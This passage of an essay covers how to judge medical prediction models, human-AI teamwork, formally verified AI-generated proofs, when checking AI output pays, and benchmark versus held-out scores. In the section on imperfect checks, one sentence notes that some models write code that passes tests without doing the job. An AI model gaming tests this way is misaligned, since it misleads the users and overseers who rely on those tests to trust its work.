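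Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who does not, and random guessing gives 0.5. In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays there and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only about 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

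*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results from outside tests at different hospitals ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83, as good as Epic had said.

One possible reason is that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected the doctors' own suspicions, much as Clever Hans's answers reflected cues from his questioners. Such a model would look accurate when tested on past records but give little warning to a doctor who had not yet thought of sepsis.

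Epic released a second version in 2022, built with a different method, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic found. The old version, running silently alongside it, scored 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse at every site. More than 100 organisations were still using the old version in August 2025.

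To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that triggers an alert | False alert rate | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% |

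Van Calster and colleagues predict this variation. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases if it had used Emory's threshold of 37. Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's threshold of 14. The model did better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing and worse at the two specialist centres, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

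The figures also depend on what counts as a success. The last column counts a flagged patient as a success if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who gets an alert wants to know whether to act now. Only 2% to 4% of the scores above the threshold were followed by sepsis within four hours.

Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Patients who already had sepsis by then had no chance of a useful alert, so Wong and colleagues left them out. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of the total.

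The model's alerts could also affect the outcomes used to test it. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert might prompt a doctor to order them, making the prediction more likely to be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. They did not study whether fewer patients died.

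### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The Michigan team could show the first sepsis model's flaws by counting its mistakes on new patients. The pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk would have passed such a test. Rich Caruana, who had worked on that project's neural network in the 1990s, revisited the case with colleagues in a 2015 paper, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The network had been the most accurate of the original models, with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a standard statistical formula.

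The model's accuracy did not make it safe to use, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients die, but only 5% of those with asthma, because they receive intensive care. A model that gives asthmatic patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated for them. It will stay calibrated on held-out patients and in any other hospital that treats asthma the same way, so external validation would make people more confident in it. The 5% becomes wrong only when a hospital uses it to decide who goes home, because 20% of asthmatic patients would die if sent home.

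Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the old data. It adds up separate contributions from each fact about the patient and from some pairs of facts, and a doctor can view each contribution as a graph. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, as well as lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. Doctors could correct those graphs without changing the rest of the model. Deleting asthma from the neural network's inputs might not have helped, because the other inputs could still have identified the same patients.

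Inspection worked here because doctors know that asthma is bad for someone with pneumonia. It would be less useful for an unfamiliar blood measurement, where nobody has a firm expectation, and it could lead doctors to delete a pattern that is surprising but true. Before using a model to decide who receives a treatment, a hospital can also check whether the patients in the data had already received that treatment. This check is easier and doesn't require looking inside the model.

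TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a checklist of 27 items that a paper about a prediction model should report. They include where the patients came from, how the researchers dealt with missing data, how well the model performed in different groups, and whether others can get the code. The checklist covers only reporting, so a paper can meet all of it and still describe a poor model.

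PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, is a tool for judging a prediction model. An appraiser answers 16 questions about the model's development and 18 about its testing, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. One concern is whether a predictor is also part of the definition of the outcome. The first Epic model would have raised this concern because it used antibiotic orders as a predictor, and they also help to define sepsis.

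Few models do well under this kind of assessment. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models* used PROBAST, a tool for assessing risk of bias, to evaluate seven models for patients who develop an abdominal infection during dialysis. It rated five at high risk of bias and could not rule out a high risk for the other two. Only one model had been externally validated under a strict definition, or three under a looser one, and nobody had tested whether any of the models improved care.

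PROBAST+AI also covers whether a study's patients and outcome fit the model's intended use. A careful appraiser of the pneumonia model might have noticed that the data came from hospital patients, while the plan was to send some patients home. But the 34 questions are about how researchers made and tested a model, so an appraiser could answer them all without learning that asthma lowered the score.

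## Trials of people acting on a system's advice

A prediction model can do well on every item of such a checklist and still lead to worse decisions, because somebody has to act on its output. Suppose that a radiologist working alone finds 80 of every 100 breast cancers, and a program finds 85, including 70 of her 80. Between them they could find 95. But she may dismiss the program's marks on the 15 cancers that she can't see herself. She may also look less carefully at scans the program hasn't marked, and find only four of the ten cancers that it misses and she used to catch. Together they would find 74, fewer than she found alone.

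The program still finds 85 cancers in 100, so a test of the program by itself would not reveal the problem. A randomised trial could reveal it by assigning patients by chance to care with or without the system and comparing the results. The two groups should contain about the same number of sick people, which nobody could assume when comparing police searches with and without dogs. The results also reflect the effects of doctors ignoring good advice or following bad advice.

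### Mammograms in Sweden

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden's breast screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to that routine or to one that used AI. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest, with the AI's help in spotting cancers.

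Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in The Lancet in January, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. Specificity was 98.5% in both, so the AI group did not have more false alarms. The new routine also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to an earlier analysis of the trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026).

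The trial mainly tested whether the new routine would miss more cancers. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per thousand women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, or 12% fewer with AI. The difference was only about 11 cases and could easily be due to chance, as the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI routine would pass if they could rule out an increase of 20%, so it passed narrowly. The trial shows that the routine is unlikely to be much worse on this measure, but not that it is better.

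The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Sánchez reports that screening detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women with AI and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the totals to about 8.0 and 6.8, although randomisation should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers. Most of the extra cancers found with AI therefore had as yet undetected counterparts in the other group. Some of those will presumably surface later, and screening is meant to find such cancers early. Others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them does no good. The trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

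A screening programme that has two radiologists read every mammogram now has good reason to adopt the Swedish routine to save their time. The trial does not justify removing radiologists, because at least one of them read every scan. It also does not show what would happen in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, because it compared the routine with reading by two. The trial tested version 1.7 of the program. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, while version 1.7 gave it to 87.1%. The newer version looks better, but the trial did not test how radiologists work with it.

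### When people have the last word

The Swedish trial compared radiologists with and without AI. A harder test is whether people with AI do better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

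When the AI was better than the people, adding people lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. When the people were better, adding AI raised performance by 0.46 standard deviations compared with the people alone. The first two rows below come from one study the review describes, which used the same design for both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
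|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing patients in written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% |

In more than 95% of the systems reviewed, a person saw the AI's answer and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one, for example, has little basis for overruling a more accurate program.

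The third row comes from a trial that Sánchez describes, in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The figures are median scores for reasoning quality. Access to the model made no significant difference, although the model scored far higher by itself. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking may explain why AI helped in mammography but not here. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes about the same reasoning as making one. The trial did not test that explanation, and with only 50 doctors it could have missed a modest benefit.

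Later work is mixed on whether the shortfall is disappearing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 review found no overall loss or gain in experiments from 2022 and 2023. But the same three researchers found a loss again in an update limited to generative AI, which produces text or images (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). Across 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples. The update also includes only peer-reviewed papers, so much of the evidence concerns models older than those now in use.

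The comparison with the better of the two is not always the right one. A hospital may not know in advance whether its doctors or the program will do better, or the law may require a doctor to decide. If the hospital can only choose between doctors with AI and doctors without it, the average result favours using AI. But as models overtake people at more tasks, giving a person the final say is likely to reduce accuracy more often.

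Pooling answers from people and AI can be better than showing a person the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases. Groups that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different mistakes. Pooling works best when members answer before seeing the others' answers, as when a second fingerprint examiner works without seeing the first examiner's conclusion.

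Another option is to divide the work. The 2026 update found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though it could not show that the division caused them. The Swedish screening routine is partly divided this way: the program sets how many radiologists will read a mammogram, and the radiologists decide whether to call the woman back.

### Bad advice and missing warnings

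Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

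These figures probably exaggerate the danger in a real clinic, where such programs make far fewer mistakes and a patient's health is at stake. But the radiologists trusted the product a lot after only ten cases without a mistake.

People may not defer more to machines than to human advisers. In another experiment, doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

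A missing warning can also mislead people. Ten British screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This is the danger in the opening example, although the researchers deliberately chose a set with many AI errors.

A more accurate system might make its users less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and did worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. Reading less carefully is a natural response to a system that seldom errs, because most checks find nothing, but it means an employer cannot count on human review to catch the remaining errors.

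Training may not solve the problem either. In a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

### Skills that may fade

Lange argued that doctors should keep weighing the evidence, partly because they might otherwise lose the ability to do so. The best-known evidence of this risk comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas that could become cancerous. AI can mark possible growths on the screen. In a study published in 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced such a system in late 2021.

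The study covered only colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They were still using AI on other patients in the second period, so the study does not show what happens once AI is taken away, although it is sometimes read that way.

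The patients in the two periods were different and had not been randomly assigned. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes several differences between the groups and adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. The later group contained more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have gone up, which makes the result more striking. But the number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed, so the missed growths may mostly have been less dangerous.

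*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often thirteen Norwegian doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies across the three periods.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
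| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first period and the last. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline in Poland may have been a temporary effect that disappears once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have relied on the system, since they found no more with it than without it. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first and last periods, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

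AI might help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI got better results in later colonoscopies, though the study covered only six doctors.

If the Polish decline is real, it also affects how to read other trials. Budzyń and colleagues point out that AI would look more useful than it is if doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. A hospital could check for such a decline by recording its doctors' unassisted detection rates before it introduces a system, then performing a random share of later procedures without the system.

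### Explanations that persuade

In many early experiments, people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but this doesn't show that the explanations helped them recognize bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those experiments was more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people alone correctly identified 51% of deceptive reviews, the AI alone 87%, and people given the AI's advice and explanations 75%. Anything that persuades people to agree with such an AI more often will improve their results, even an explanation with no useful information in it.

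Bansal and colleagues used an AI that was about as accurate as its users. They asked 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school entrance test. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did no better than just showing how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

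In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure from written cases and X-rays. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, their accuracy fell to about 62%. When they also saw an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray behind the prediction, their accuracy was about 64%, a difference that could be due to chance.

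Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues had argued in 2021 that such explanations are too unreliable to justify individual decisions, and that hospitals should depend on rigorous validation instead. A highlighted patch of lung shows which part of the image influenced the model's output, but not which feature there mattered or whether it was a good reason for the diagnosis. Jabbour's results support this argument. Inspection did catch the pneumonia model's asthma error, an error that validation would have missed, but in that case specialists inspected the whole model before anyone used it. A doctor with a waiting patient and one highlighted X-ray is much less likely to spot a general fault.

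Frontier models' explanations are in plain language, which may make them easier to check but also more persuasive. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral judgement of a situation, along with its written reasoning. They had planted errors in some of the reasoning, and asked each person whether the reasoning they saw contained an error.

| Reasoning shown | People who reported an error |
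|---|---|
| No planted error | 16% |
| Contradiction | 69% |
| Invented detail | 66% |
| Missing step | 39% |

People were fairly good at noticing contradictions and fabrications, but they missed most of the gaps. Gaps were also the most common fault in the reasoning that models produced without interference. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. Their trust closely tracked their agreement with the verdict. The question invited people to look for errors, so they would probably notice fewer in ordinary use. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off with the verdict alone.

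Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, suspect that displayed reasoning makes people more likely to defer to a model. They argue that a chain of thought makes the model look like a person thinking, whether or not it reflects how the model reached its answer. Users who also believe that the model knows more than they do may then let its judgement replace their own. Lack and colleagues therefore want to discourage people from asking models for reasons. They did not test their argument in an experiment, and they accept that displayed reasoning does not always increase deference. They cite a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations, including some written by a language model, left lay people more inclined to follow the AI, while experienced doctors were better at resisting its wrong answers.

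Their advice goes further than the evidence supports. People in Park's experiment rated their trust at 2.3 out of 7 when the reasoning contradicted itself and 3.2 when it was sound, a distinction they could not have made without seeing the reasoning. The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues also links explanations to larger gains from AI, whereas their 2024 review found no significant effect. But those gains are measured against people working alone, so they could come from people agreeing more often with a system that is better than they are. To tell whether explanations help people judge answers or only make them agree more, researchers would have to show the reasoning to a random half of users and compare how often each half accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

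## Checking each output instead of trusting its source

An explanation matters less when the user can check the answer itself. In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, found the two prime factors of RSA-896, a 270-digit number that codebreakers had been trying to factor as a public challenge. RSA encryption is secure only as long as nobody can recover two large primes from their product. Weis (2026) gives both factors in *RSA-896*, and a laptop can multiply them in a fraction of a second to check the result. A reader can check the last three digits by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, which multiply to 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391.

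Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs). *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. People can accept the result without knowing how the software works or how often Claude's code is wrong.

Sixteen days before RSA-896 was factored, Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit number (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). In the post, Lu credited "good old pencil and paper". Hall (2026) questioned this in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, and Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Lu used Devin, an AI coding agent. Whichever account is true, the factors are correct, because multiplying them gives RSA-260.

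Multiplying the proposed factors always exposes a wrong pair, so the check has a false alert rate of zero and a positive predictive value of 100% at any base rate. A model that found the right factors once in a thousand attempts would cost more to run than one that always found them, but the answers that passed would be just as trustworthy. The check applies only to the answer being tested, though. Predicting how soon somebody will factor a 2048-bit number would require evidence about the method.

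### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take years and still miss a gap. A formal proof has been checked, usually by computer, down to the basic rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had written 13 million lines in 11 days.

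That proof uses Lean, the most popular proof-checking software among mathematicians. A Lean proof starts with the theorem, stated in Lean's programming language. The statement relies on definitions, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library with more than 700 contributors. The proof may also use a few axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Everything else has to follow in tiny steps, such as concluding "B" from "A" and "if A then B". A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules.

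The kernel does not check whether the statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A line of code states that for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made the statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous. If the code required *a* to be both odd and even, the theorem would be true only because no such number exists, and the kernel would accept a very short proof.

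Sometimes the Lean code that comes with a paper proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard says OpenAI never claimed it did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

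A written proof can be wrong even when its formal version is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that an AI translating a written argument into Lean may change it until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not match its written proof. Readers can still rely on the theorem, because Lean checked a proof of it, but they can't assume that every step of the written proof is sound.

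### Seventeen million lines

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no version that a person could read. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of ½, apart from the "trivial" ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros govern how prime numbers are distributed.

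People can check that the formal statement expresses the Riemann Hypothesis without following the proof. Mathlib already contained the statement, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so nobody could have worded it to suit Alpöge's proof. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, shows that two of the files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. A mathematician who wants to know what Alpöge proved can read those two files and the definitions they use.

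*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct the day after the release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two programs had confirmed that it proved exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker got through nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems in just over three minutes.

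Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a separate check and found that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out an extra assumption hidden in the 17 million lines. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same statements, and it passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day.

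Checkers can be wrong too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, produced with AI's help, of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each program. Lean's developers fixed theirs within an hour of receiving a report that isolated it, and nanoda's had been fixed a week before that.

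Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura, who created Lean, reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used AI to look for other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all the mistakes the AI found.

Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. As de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), that proof assumes standard set theory is consistent, and it does not cover bugs in the software that turns con-leche into a running program. Claude wrote con-leche under close human supervision. Claude also helped find the Riemann proof and run both Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks, so these safeguards are less independent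 than they look. But other checkers, written by people, accepted the Riemann proof, and anyone with about 100 GB of memory can repeat the test.

The remaining doubt is much smaller than for a long proof that only people have read. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

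### The four-colour debate

Long before Lean, philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody could read. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases, which a computer worked through. Appel and Haken wrote that nobody could check the proof without a computer.

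In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting the four-color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. No one could survey the whole argument, so belief in it rested partly on the experiment of running a computer. He imagined Martians whose greatest mathematician, Simon, had proved so many results that they began to accept "Simon says" as a proof. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" had the same form, but differed because people had evidence that computers are reliable.

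Paul Teller argued in 1980 that surveying a proof is how people check that it is a proof, and is not part of what makes it one. In his view, computers therefore extended people's ability to check proofs without changing what a proof is. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued that mathematicians had always relied on experience, for example when they trusted long hand calculations.

Tymoczko was right that confidence in such a proof depends partly on machines working properly. But anyone who doubts a Lean proof can run it through a different checker on a different computer, whereas the Martians could rely only on Simon's record. A Lean proof is therefore more like Weis's factors than Simon's claims.

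The 1976 proof was harder to recheck. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996) gave up trying, because they would have had to write a lot of software and enter descriptions of 1,478 graphs by hand. They devised a new proof instead, which also needed a computer. The computer scientist John McCarthy had argued in a *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) that the remedy was more computing, with a program proved correct.

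In 2000 Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, formally verified part of the code for the four-colour proof. This left open whether he had correctly specified what the code was supposed to do, so he formalised the proof of the entire theorem, finishing in 2005. After that, a reader had to understand only the theorem's statement about maps, which is far simpler than a specification of the code.

### Relying on a result and understanding it

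*Proofs Versus Experiments* reports that some early critics of the four-colour proof accepted that it was correct but complained that it lacked structure and elegance. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a broader complaint about AI in a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal of understanding.

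Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding, because nobody could do it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught. The medallists fear that AI companies will produce true statements faster than anyone can absorb them, and that students will lose the problems they use to develop their skills. A kernel can quickly check whether a proof is valid, but nobody has a similar test of whether people have learned anything from it.

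Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) includes a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. Nguyen agrees that understanding is what matters but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Interpreting what an AI produces may likewise take many people.

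Whether a lack of understanding matters depends on what someone wants to do with the result. Alpöge's release also proves a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis. If that version is true, a test that Gary Miller published in 1976 can establish for certain that a number is prime. For Weis's first factor, a computer would have to try about 193,000 values, which takes minutes. The person running the test relies on the hypothesis but doesn't need to know why it is true. (Other tests don't need the hypothesis at all.)

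A mathematician who wants to extend the proof to other functions does need to know why it works, and learning that will take longer. Two days after the release, Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, but it still depends on 13 hypotheses that it doesn't prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

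### Checks that catch only some mistakes

Few tasks have a check as good as multiplication or a Lean kernel. The programmer who asked a model about a change to a payroll system can run tests, but those cover only some of the situations the system will have to handle. If 300 randomly chosen payslips come out right, then by the rule of three, up to 1% of payslips could still be wrong. A random sample may also miss rare cases, such as an employee who changed jobs on February 29.

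Once a check can pass wrong answers, the model's record matters again. Suppose a set of tests passes all correct programs and 10% of faulty ones. If half of a model's programs are correct, about 91% of those that pass will be correct. On a harder task, where only 2% of its programs are correct, the figure falls to about 17%. The model might still produce a passing program on the harder task if it keeps trying, and a programmer who saw only the final result could not tell the two cases apart. Some models also write code that passes the tests without doing the job.

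Many checks, such as searches after a drug dog's alert or laboratory tests after an arson dog's, reveal false alarms but not misses. Similarly, a model that finds a bug in a change to a payroll system can identify the faulty line, and a programmer can confirm the bug in minutes. If the model labels the change safe, there is no such line to check, and the programmer would have to look for bugs everywhere to confirm the answer.

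Essays and plans are even harder to check. An editor can quickly check an essay's quotations and dates, but has to know the subject or read up on it to tell whether the essay leaves out the best opposing argument. Reading up may take as long as writing the essay. A company can check the arithmetic in a business plan, but it may not learn whether customers will buy the product until it has spent the money.

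### When checking pays

Suppose a model's answer is right with probability *p*. Checking it costs *c*, doing the work oneself costs *w*, and acting on a wrong answer costs *L*. Assume for now that the check catches every mistake and that people make none when they do the work themselves. The expected costs are then

- (1 − *p*) × *L* for using the answer unchecked;
- *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w* for checking it and redoing the work if it is wrong; and
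- *w* for doing the work without the model.

Checking takes fewer hours than doing the work when *c* is less than *p* × *w*, and fewer than using the answer unchecked when *c* is less than (1 − *p*) × (*L* − *w*). The table gives the hours for a model that is right 90% of the time on a task that takes a person ten hours.

| Time to check | Cost of a mistake | Use unchecked | Check first | Do it oneself |
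|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 50 hours | 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 9.5 hours | 50 hours | 5 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 9.5 hours | 500 hours | 50 | 10.5 | 10 |

A model is very useful when the user can check its answers quickly. When checking is slow, the user does best to accept answers unchecked if mistakes do little harm, and to ignore the model if mistakes do serious harm.

Now suppose that the half-hour check catches only half of the wrong answers. If a missed mistake wastes 50 hours, checking first takes an average of 3.5 hours, including time lost to missed mistakes, and is still the best choice. If a missed mistake wastes 500 hours, that average rises to 26 hours, and the user would do better to spend ten hours on the work. To choose, the user needs to know how often the model is right on this kind of task and how many of its mistakes the check misses.

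## Frontier models' test scores and their real work

Developers publish frontier models' scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an agreed way of marking the answers. These scores are a weaker guide to how often a model is right in real work than certification tests are to how well detection dogs search. Explosive detection teams that did well on the standard test generally did well in realistic searches too. Benchmarks are less reliable because their designers favour tasks that are easy to mark, and because developers can train a model on tasks like those in the test without making it better at anything else.

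Mercor's *OTS Held Out GDPval Leaderboard* allows a rough check for this kind of training. GDPval is a public benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Mercor, a company that supplies tests and training data to AI developers, compares models' scores on the public tasks with their scores on similar tasks that it holds back. These are the five models at the top of its list.

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
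|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

All five models did worse on the held-out tasks, which may be harder. But Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks and highest on the held-out ones, which is odd if both sets measure the same ability. The other four may have learned the public tasks too well, like the dogs that memorised their cancer samples.

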